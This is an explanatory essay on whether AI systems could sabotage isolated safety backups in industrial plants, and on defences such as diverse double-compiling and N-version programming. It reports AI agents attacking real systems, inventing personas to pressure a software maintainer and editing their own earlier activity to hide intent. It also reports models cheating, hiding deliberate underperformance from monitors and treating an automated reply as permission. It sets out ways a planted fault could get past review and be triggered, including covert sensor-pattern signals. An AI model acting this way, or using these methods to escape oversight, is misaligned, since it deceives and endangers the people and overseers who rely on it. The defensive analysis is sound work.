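*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

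| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so they don't exclude a moderate loss of skill. The trial counted polyps of a certain size rather than adenomas. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

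These studies do not settle whether a few months of AI assistance harms doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of a loss in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. A plant operator whose AI runs all day for years gets much less practice, so the risk to the operator's skills could be greater than either study suggests.

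### Ways to find a faulty procedure

Switching the AI off for an afternoon and asking the operators to run the column usually reveals lost skill, but a wrong limit in a written procedure can go unnoticed through many such tests.

People have an advantage over a chip because they can notice that an instruction makes no sense. If a routine procedure tells an operator to close a valve that doesn't exist, the operator will find out the first time they follow it. Regular use tends to expose subtler mistakes too. If an operator has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake each time, finding it would take ten uses on average, which means ten days for a procedure used daily and a century for one used once every ten years.

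Operators also get very little experience with rare emergencies. If five crews share the shifts and the column loses its cooling once in ten years, a given crew will face the problem about once in fifty years. Most operators would retire without seeing it, and those who did see it might notice the error only when the relief valve opened.

The most direct remedy is to recalculate the important limits from physics. For the column, an engineer needs the relief valve's opening pressure, the rate at which pressure rises without cooling, and the time needed to shut off the steam. The first is usually marked on the valve, the second follows from the heat supplied by the steam and the size of the column, and the third can be measured with a stopwatch. The engineer should do the calculation before reading the AI-assisted procedure, to avoid looking for reasons why 6 might be right. This takes a skilled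 person's time, so a plant would probably do it only for the limits that matter most. Recalculating also can't show whether a procedure lists the right telephone number or puts its steps in a sensible order.

Comparing the procedure with an older edition takes less work. If the plant kept a copy from before it used AI, a change from 5 to 6 bar would stand out, and somebody could ask for the reason. There might be a good one, such as a new relief valve. But new equipment has no older edition, and a new format can make the comparison difficult. Sinha Roy and colleagues had this problem at the test facility. Its existing approved safety analysis used an older template with a very different structure, so they couldn't compare the two documents section by section.

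Drills on the real equipment catch other problems, such as a missing tool or a wheel too stiff to turn. They are less likely to catch the wrong threshold, because no sensible plant manager would let the pressure climb towards 7 bar to test a document. In a typical drill, an instructor announces that the pressure has reached 6 bar and the operator walks to the valve. Everyone follows the procedure, so the drill counts as a success.

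The drill is much more useful if someone times the operator. Once staff know that shutting off the steam takes five minutes, they can use the relief pressure and the rate of pressure rise to work out that 6 bar is too late to start. The crew can practise the same actions at a safe pressure and do the arithmetic afterwards.

Instructors who learned the job without AI may remember the old limit, or at least find the new one odd. However, in Vicente and Matute's online experiments, the last group practised without AI first, and this did not protect them once the AI began advising them. Experienced instructors have had far more practice, but they may also defer to an official procedure, especially when the simulator and the exam match it. A plant could ask them to write down the critical limits from memory before they see the new version, then investigate every difference.

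## What a planted fault needs to defeat an isolated backup

Nobody can send commands to an isolated fallback from outside, so a planted fault has to be inside it already and act without further help. Four things all have to happen:

1. An AI, or a person who has corrupted it, plants a fault in a part, a build tool or a document.
2. The fault gets past the people and programs that review the work.
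3. The altered part ends up in the fallback.
4. Something sets the fault off while people are relying on the fallback, and not earlier, when they could still repair it.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain with hardware trojans and the altered copy of strip, but no AI is known to have completed all four steps.

### Whether an AI would plant a fault

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, is one of the closest published assessments of this problem. It considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might leave backdoors in the company's code for future models to use. Such a backdoor would be hard for staff to notice and fairly easy for a later model to find. The worry about backups is similar, because a fault in one might also outlast the model that planted it.

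Anthropic thought this would take only a few actions, but very difficult ones. Code already contains plenty of accidental weaknesses, so a backdoor would have to be much more useful than those. The company gave three reasons for thinking the risk was small, and rated each as moderately strong. The model hadn't sabotaged important internal code in tests that gave it the opportunity. Staff, automated monitors and checks on proposed code changes would probably catch a clumsy attempt. Ordinary security measures, such as limits on internet traffic, would also make a backdoor harder to use. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible".

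Some of this reasoning doesn't apply to a backup. Limits on internet traffic can stop a backdoor that needs an intruder to connect to it, but a fault that stops firmware from closing a valve needs no connection. A company that makes valve controllers may also have much weaker monitoring than Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted assessment for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. It agreed with the overall rating and with the conclusion that code backdoors added little risk. But it was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. METR had also seen the model cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. It recommended expanding the automatic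 monitoring of Claude Code, which covered only about 10% of use. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says the only change at this stage was to the wording of one minor point.

METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is some evidence against open misbehaviour, but almost none against dormant faults, which cause no incidents until something triggers them.

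According to Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), serious harm from sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on how closely people monitored them.

The company's ratings changed only slightly over the next few months. Anthropic considered code backdoors again in its April report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In June, it corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low". In its August risk report, it raised its company-wide rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security aspects.

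By then the company knew that its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic later published an assessment of four such incidents, all during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly dismissed signs that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make those signs clearer and reran the model from that point, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

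Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. But its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so clean results on the earlier models are somewhat less reassuring. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

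### Attacks that nobody asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge on a simulated network, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

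The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In a related case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

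An AI has now tried, on its own initiative, to plant a fault in real software and get it past a human reviewer. However, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave outside systems alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing filters.

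The agents were also trying to finish a task, which AISI gives as the basic explanation for their behavior. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. A fault that stays dormant for five years would not help an agent solve a challenge this week. The incident is therefore evidence that some models will attack outside software when it helps with their current task, but it is not evidence that any model has a long-term plan against fallbacks.

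AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, again with its filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

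Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes earlier AISI results, published when OpenAI released the model. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not address internet use, but in only two of 500 when they prohibited it. Astra often noticed that its environment might be a simulation, and it may have attacked for that reason. A model could equally behave better because it suspects a test, so these rates are a poor guide to what it would do in a real software company.

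Some tests look for sabotage more directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, using scenarios the models could not reliably tell from real work, and found no confirmed sabotage. AISI also saw no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra.

Models are also becoming more capable of such attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, although its builders had planted no weaknesses. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Again, the filters were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

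Those models could try an idea, see what happened and adjust it. An AI that plants a fault in an isolated controller gets no such feedback once the controller leaves the supplier. The fault has to work the first time, perhaps years later, in a plant the AI has never seen. The AI might get some practice on the supplier's test bench, but people are also looking for faults there.

### Getting past review

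Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, when researchers told it to. The company later told METR that this experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower.

A second AI may be a poor reviewer because the first can mislead it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the attacks on real systems. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours. Gooding also describes OpenAI tests in which researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it. Monitors reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one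 benchmark and none on another.

Even a weak reviewer can be a serious obstacle, though, if one discovery leads to a wider search. Anthropic argues that catching a fairly low percentage of attempted backdoors would probably be enough, because staff would then look for the others and could withdraw the model. If reviewers had a 10% chance of recognising each planted fault as sabotage, an AI that planted 20 would have an 88% chance of being caught at least once. Planting only one or two would be safer for the AI, but those might never reach a fallback.

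This argument works only if reviewers recognise the fault as sabotage. The maintainer in AISI's incident saw a stranger's code, recommended by several dubious accounts. A programmer at a controller company is more likely to see a time limit that is slightly too short, or a missing check for one unusual reading. People make mistakes like these every day, so the programmer would correct that fault and nobody would look for the others, leaving the fallback exposed to them.

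### Reaching the right equipment

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of a fault crossing into an isolated system. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm reached the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection. It could spread through USB drives, local networks and the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. The security company Symantec traced its spread to five organisations in Iran, so someone who worked with the plant probably carried it in without knowing.

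Once on an engineer's computer, Stuxnet replaced the software library that the programming tool used to communicate with the controllers. It could then add its own code to a controller. If an engineer read the controller's program back to check it, the replacement library left that code out of the copy the engineer saw.

The code took effect only if it found particular equipment. One version looked for at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from either of two manufacturers, running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that suits enrichment centrifuges. After monitoring them for about 13 days, the code raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. By outside estimates, the plant had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

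Stuxnet recognized its target from the equipment around it, so it needed no outside signal, and isolating the plant did not stop it. But its builders must have known the plant in great detail, and they had people to carry out the operation. Even so, the worm spread to tens of thousands of other computers, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it while investigating a customer's problem in Iran.

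An AI that writes code for general use would have trouble aiming a fault so precisely. Suppose it adds one to a network library that thousands of products contain. If the fault takes effect widely, someone will probably investigate it long before an AI defects. If it takes effect only in one model of controller, that controller may never use the library. Mythos 5, for example, had little control over which 15 systems installed its package.

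An AI that works on the fallback itself has little difficulty recognizing it as safety equipment. For example, an agent that ports the firmware of an emergency shutdown controller can read the controller's purpose and the names of the valves in the documentation. A plant with limited time for checking should therefore start with the parts that an AI could easily have identified as safety equipment, and check general-purpose libraries later.

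### What could set the fault off

Timing is difficult for a saboteur. A fault that takes effect too early will show up in a drill or an ordinary breakdown, and one that takes effect too late gives people time to regain control. If the backup is properly isolated, the fault also has to work without outside messages, which is possible in several ways.

The simplest trigger is a date. An AI that controlled when it defected could set the date in advance and write it into every part it worked on, but it would have to commit years ahead. If its owners replaced it before then, the controllers would fail on a day when everything else was working, and staff could repair them. Staff can also test for a date trigger by setting the clock on a spare controller forward one day at a time. Twenty years is 7,305 days, so at one minute per day the test would take about five days. It would miss a trigger that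 also needed a second condition.

A fault can also be triggered by how long the equipment has been running, and programmers have created such triggers by accident. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that each generator control unit on the Boeing 787 would shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter in its software would overflow. If a crew had switched on all four main units at the same time, all four would have shut down together and the aircraft would have lost its AC power. The agency ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again regularly.

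A trigger based on continuous running time works particularly well against a fallback, because emergencies last longer than drills. If staff run a backup controller for four hours each month, the drills will never trigger a fault that needs 72 hours of continuous running. But the plant may need that controller for weeks if the AI has defected. An occasional week-long drill would expose the fault, though it would cost far more than a four-hour one.

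Some triggers are rare inputs, such as the byte sequence that activated King and colleagues' processor trojan. Isolation prevents such an input from arriving over the network, but operators still type values into the controller, and technicians still connect laptops to it. A hostile AI could try to persuade one of them to enter a particular number, but it would need that person's cooperation when people had good reason to be suspicious.

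Sensor readings are harder to shut out, because a controller has to measure the process it controls. Suppose the AI runs a distillation column while an isolated backup controller monitors the pressure with its own sensors. The AI could move the pressure slightly up and down in a fixed pattern, and the backup would register it, so the column would connect the two systems even without a cable between them.

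The pattern would need to be long enough not to occur by chance. If the controller takes a reading every 30 seconds and each is equally likely to be high or low, a particular pattern of 20 readings will turn up about once a year. A pattern of 40 readings, which takes 20 minutes to send, will turn up about once in a million years. Real pressures are not random like this, and noise could spoil the signal, but an AI that controlled the column every day would have plenty of time to learn what the sensors could detect. The plant can prevent this by keeping the backup switched off until somebody has disconnected the AI, but then the backup could not take over instantly.

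Finally, a fault may need no trigger. A valve motor might be strong enough to close the valve in a drill but too weak to close it against the full flow of an emergency. The column procedure in which operators act at 6 bar instead of 5 would have the same effect. These faults are the easiest to plant and look just like ordinary mistakes, but they are also the ones good engineering practice is best at finding. A test at full flow will expose the weak motor whether or not anyone chose it on purpose.

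### Keeping a hardware trigger from firing

In *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011) proposed a way to protect a processor without finding the trojan. They tried to keep each part of the chip from receiving the information a trigger needs.

To block triggers based on time, engineers first test a unit of the chip for a fixed number of clock cycles. If it behaves correctly throughout, the finished processor resets the unit at least that often. A trojan set to trigger after a longer count restarts from zero at each reset, so it never reaches that count.

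For triggers based on a particular value, the processor scrambles data before a unit receives it. A memory unit, for example, only has to store a number and return it later. The processor can combine the number with a random one first and reverse the change afterwards, so the memory unit never sees the value that the trojan is waiting for. This is harder with a unit that has to calculate something, but the mathematics sometimes allows it. To square a number *x*, the processor can choose a random number *y*, send *xy* to the squaring unit and divide the answer by *y*²:

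(*xy*)² ÷ *y*² = *x*²

The unit does the work without receiving *x*. Other trojans are triggered by several events in a certain order, and the processor can prevent this by changing the order or adding dummy events. In simulations with standard test programs, these measures slowed the processor by less than 1% on average.

Resetting and scrambling defenses have to be part of the chip's design, so operators can't add them to existing controllers. They also cover only digital triggers, so they would not cover Yang and colleagues' capacitor, which counts by storing charge, or any fault that is active from the start. The circuits that do the resetting and scrambling must themselves be trustworthy, but they are much smaller than the processor, so people could check them more thoroughly.

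A plant can imitate the resets by restarting its controllers every week, as the airlines had to do with the 787. This is weaker than the hardware version because firmware can usually write to permanent storage, so a malicious program could save its count before the restart and resume it afterwards. The plant cannot scramble the pressure readings, since the controller has to act on them, but it could smooth them enough to blur a deliberate pattern.

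### How separate copies could act together

A fault that depends on a signal needs one AI to plant it and another to send the signal years later. The two AIs might not need to exchange messages, but if they do, people may be able to intercept the messages. Investigators found those that AISI's agents had left on a public website, for example.

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to make similar choices in similar situations. Suppose one copy writes a controller's firmware and picks a pressure pattern as the trigger. Another copy, which later runs the plant, could guess the trigger by working out which pattern it would have picked. People can do something similar. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station.

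A copy that reviews the firmware might use the same reasoning to recognise the fault, work out what it was for and let it through. Anthropic worries about backdoors that later models can easily find for a similar reason. METR adds that some text might look harmless to people but still cause a model to misbehave, including the model acting as the monitor. It recommends using several different models for important reviews, ideally along with people.

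There are good reasons to doubt that silent coordination between copies would work reliably. The copies would all need the same hostile goal and would have to act on it without any encouragement. A coding agent sees different instructions and files from an agent that runs a chemical plant, and chance affects the answers of both. By the time of the defection, the plant may be using a later model that would act differently or not help its predecessor. AISI's agents cooperated by leaving messages, and Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents, but neither investigation tested whether copies can coordinate silently.

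If one copy can guess a trigger, the plant's engineers may be able to guess it too. They could ask the same model many times where it would hide a fault and what would set it off, then test the most common answers. A hostile model might give false answers, but it would have to do so consistently.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Assume that the AI running a plant has defected, and take one part of the fallback that the same AI worked on. For illustration, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the AI planted a fault in that part. If it did, there is a 0.5 chance that the fault got past review. A fault that did so has a 0.3 chance of reaching this fallback, and one that reached it has a 0.5 chance of going off at the right time. The chance that all four happen is:

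0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

So the part has a 1.5% chance of failing because of sabotage. Now suppose that the fallback has 20 such parts, that they are independent of each other and that any one can disable it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

This 26% would be *c* in the earlier formula for *q*, far higher than the 1% the example used for ordinary failures.

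The four numbers are guesses, and errors in them multiply. If the true values are each half as large, the chance for one part falls by a factor of 16 and the total falls to about 2%. With the original guesses but five parts instead of 20, the total is about 7%.

The least realistic assumption is that the faults are independent. If one model worked on every part, it probably planted faults in many of them or in none. All its faults might also share a trigger and so go off together. The table shows the results for these cases and also includes a backup with two redundant parts, which fails only if both parts fail.

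| What the parts have in common | At least one of 20 parts fails | Both of two redundant parts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 0.02% |
| Whether the AI planted faults | 16% | 0.11% |
| Whether it planted faults, and whether the trigger fires | 10% | 0.23% |
| All four steps | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A shared origin makes it less likely that at least one of the 20 parts fails, because the faults are concentrated in fewer scenarios, but it also makes redundancy less effective. A second copy cuts the risk from 1.5% to 0.02% if the two parts are independent, but does not reduce the risk if they share every step. An engineer who installs two controllers and assumes they are independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 60.

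The table leaves out the risk that planting faults widely would expose the AI. If the AI planted a fault in each of the 20 parts and each fault had an even chance of getting past review, reviewers would find about ten, and the chance that they would find none is about one in a million. The 16% and 10% figures therefore hold only if people correct about ten faults from the same source without suspecting a common cause. That could happen if the faults look like ordinary bugs and turn up over several years at different companies. It is much less likely if somebody records which model wrote each part and compares the faults that reviewers find.

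## Checking by independent rebuilding, diverse versions and proof

Reading source code will not reveal a change that a build tool makes later, but anyone who has the source can rebuild the program with different tools and compare the results. A company can also have several programmers or AI systems write the same program separately and compare the versions' outputs, or ask for a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. None of these checks requires trusting whoever wrote the program, though each relies on something else that might be faulty.

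### Compiling a compiler twice

Thompson's attack works because people normally build a new compiler with an older copy of the same one. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how a second compiler can expose it. In his demonstration, the suspect was tcc, a small C compiler that is itself written in C, and the second compiler was GCC. The procedure has four steps:

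1. Compile tcc's source with the suspect copy of tcc. The result should be identical to the suspect copy. This only confirms that tcc gives the same output every time, since a compiler with Thompson's changes would also reproduce itself.
2. Compile the same source with GCC to get a second copy of tcc.
3. Compile the source once more with that second copy to get a third.
4. Compare the third copy with the suspect one, bit by bit.

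The second copy will look quite different from the suspect one, because GCC and tcc generate different instructions. But it follows tcc's source code, so it should translate any program exactly as an untampered tcc would. When it compiles tcc's source, the resulting third copy should be identical to an untampered tcc. The suspect copy never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot influence the result. If the suspect copy had contained Thompson's changes, the third copy would lack them and would differ from it.

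The conclusion holds only if GCC interprets tcc's source the same way tcc does and the compiler settings are the same. GCC and the computer it runs on must also be free of any hidden change that affects this job, but they don't have to be trustworthy in general. A copy of GCC that added a secret password to login programs but left tcc alone would still give the right answer.

An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which second compiler the defender will pick. The defender can choose one years after the attack, or even write one. This second compiler can be very slow, because it only has to compile one program.

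A mismatch does not prove sabotage, because compilers sometimes put the date in their output or use leftover values from memory. Wheeler had to fix several innocent problems before his comparison worked. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof of the method and applies it to four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

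A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source code. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives an example from 2016, when people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. If the compiler's source contained that feature, its binary would still have matched. A weakness that an AI writes into the source would also pass the comparison. People still have to read the code, but after a match they know that the source they are reading corresponds to the binary.

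Reviewers also have to read the source code of every version. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds a self-copying change to the source of one release and deletes it from the next. If the company builds the later release with the earlier one, the change survives in the binary even though the latest source is clean. An AI that worked on a compiler for a single release could leave such a change behind. Repeating the procedure for each release and reviewing each change to the source would expose it.

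Most plants could not do any of this themselves, because they don't have the source code for their controllers. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation could run the comparison and publish a digital fingerprint of each program that passes. The supplier would have to show its source code only to that organisation. Chips are harder to check because they have no bits to compare, though Wheeler mentions an X-ray technique that might image a whole chip without destroying it.

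### Rebuilding ordinary software

Reproducible builds extend the comparison to ordinary software. Two builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons, such as the time of the build or the order in which a computer lists its files. Developers remove these differences until every build produces the same bits. Someone else can then repeat the build on another computer and check that the supplier's program came from the published source.

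This would help against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because an outsider who built from the original source would have got a different program from the one the company shipped. It would have helped less against another case Malka and colleagues cite, the backdoor discovered in 2024 in the compression tool xz. The payload was hidden in files that came with the software, and the normal build process activated it, so anyone who rebuilt the same package in the same way would have reproduced the backdoor.

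The altered copy of strip in the NixOS experiment can escape both kinds of comparison. Suppose a reviewer suspects the NixOS copy of GCC and rebuilds it with a second compiler, Clang, but otherwise uses the usual NixOS tools. Clang compiles GCC's source, the new GCC compiles it again, and the altered strip processes the result each time. The final copy contains the same hidden code as the suspect one, so the two match. A reproducible build from the same bootstrap seed has the same weakness.

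Wheeler's paper contains a remedy, which is to treat every program that takes part in the build as a suspect and to rebuild all of them on a computer that uses none of them. In the case of strip, the reviewer would:

1. Compile strip's source on a different operating system, with tools that did not come from the NixOS seed.
2. Rebuild the other programs, using the new copy of strip instead of the old one.
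3. Compare the results with the programs that NixOS distributes.

The new strip comes from clean source, so it should process files as an uncompromised copy would. Any program to which the old strip had added code would then differ from its rebuilt version. Malka and colleagues did not test this, but it would probably work, since Firefox was free of the hidden code only because its build skips strip.

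### Starting from 357 bytes

A more thorough approach is to remove most of the ready-made tools. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how Guix, another version of Linux, did this in 2023. More than 22,000 Guix packages now trace back to a seed of 357 bytes, whereas NixOS starts from about twenty complete programs.

The seed, hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores the comments and turns each pair of digits into one byte. The pair 58, for example, is an instruction that takes a value off the processor's stack. The source of hex0 is a file of the same kind, so a patient person with a processor manual could check all 714 digits against the binary. For this reason, the Guix manual counts the binary as source code.

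hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which helps to build the next one, and a few stages later there is a simple compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a C compiler. Mes leads to tcc, tcc to an old version of GCC, and that to the rest of the system. Strip also has to come from source at some point in this chain, so an attacker would have no ready-made copy to alter.

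When Guix announced the result, however, the process still relied on some ready-made software. A 25-megabyte program called Guile ran the first builds. It was more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, so something could easily be hidden in it. The builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel. The method worked only on PC processors, and support for others was still to come. A company whose controllers use ARM chips could have built their firmware on such a PC, but only after extending the chain to an ARM compiler.

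A small seed also does not make the later stages easier to review. Each stage has source code that people can read, but GCC alone has far more than one person could check.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

A company can check the source code itself by commissioning several versions of a program and running them side by side. This is called N-version programming, and it is less useful the more often the versions fail together.

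Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues later repeated. The 27 programmers were students at two American universities. Knight and Leveson ran the students' missile-launch programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

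Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Eight failed together on two of those inputs.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' mathematics rather than on the specification, which they had rewritten after the Research Triangle Institute ran into ambiguities in an earlier version.

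They warned that the result might not apply to other programs and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the research. The repetition by Ron and colleagues with AI coding agents supports the original finding:

| | Human programmers (Knight and Leveson) | AI coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
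|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Expected inputs with two or more failures, if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Actual inputs with two or more failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| Pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 0 | 121 |

The last row shows that the AI programs often failed on the same inputs. Of the 210 pairs of AI programs in which both failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. No two of the human programs that failed had the same number of failures, so no two failed on exactly the same inputs. The third and fourth rows may make the AI programs seem more independent than the human ones because they count an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

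In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different coding agents. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would cover them.

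### How often language models make the same errors

The missile program is only one programming problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates solutions written by twelve models to 224 programming problems. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program and 0.91 when five programs voted. That gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the figure was 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

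Asking for the program in a different way or telling the model to be unconventional made almost no difference. Using a different programming language helped a little, and using a different model helped most. The programs overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest value the problem allowed, which is a bad sign for a fallback that has to work in unusual conditions. However, many of the models were small or fairly old, and the researchers had left out problems that were very easy or very hard for most of the models.

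Studies of questions with fixed answers support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

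*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, found lower correlations, ranging from 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. Those figures include correct answers as well as errors, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

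Researchers disagree about whether better models will make better checks on each other. Kim and colleagues, who studied multiple-choice answers and résumé ratings, found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Nogueira and colleagues, who studied programs, found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The different tasks may explain the different results. A company that wants two AI-written versions should measure how often its chosen models fail together on similar work, rather than assume that different brands are enough.

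The same problem affects AI reviewers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

### What a second AI-written version is worth

Suppose two programs each give a wrong answer on one input in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one input in a million, and comparing their answers will reveal almost every error. But if a third of each program's errors are shared, both will be wrong on one input in 3,000.

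The comparison still catches two thirds of the errors, which may justify the cost of a second version. But the remaining risk is more than 300 times what a planner would get by multiplying the two failure rates. The one-third figure is an illustration, though roughly a third of failures also remained when Ron and colleagues had three programs vote. Voting helped most with the worst programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

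None of these studies measured sabotage. A model trying to disable a fallback could put the same fault in both versions if it wrote both, and the second version would then give no protection. If the versions come from unrelated models, a saboteur has to corrupt both models or rely on them independently introducing faults that work together. That is considerably harder, so a second model probably protects better against sabotage than the figures for ordinary errors suggest. But the models may have learned from the same poisoned data, or one may have learned from the other.

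It also matters what the fallback does when the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A shutdown valve could work the same way, closing whenever either program called for it. A fault could then keep the valve open only if it were in both programs and took effect in both at the same time. The drawback is that a fault in just one program could shut down the plant at any time.

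This does not work for equipment that has no safe state to fall back on. If a distillation column has to keep running and its two programs disagree, the plant needs a third version or an operator to determine which is right.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof can cover triggers that neither tests nor a second version would reveal. Engineers first state the requirement in a formal language. A valve controller, for example, might be required to command the valve to close within ten milliseconds of a shutdown signal, whatever its sensors have read before. Engineers then need a series of logical steps showing that the program always meets the requirement. Finding those steps can take years, but a program called a proof checker can verify each one by fixed rules. The core of a checker can be small enough for a few people to review thoroughly.

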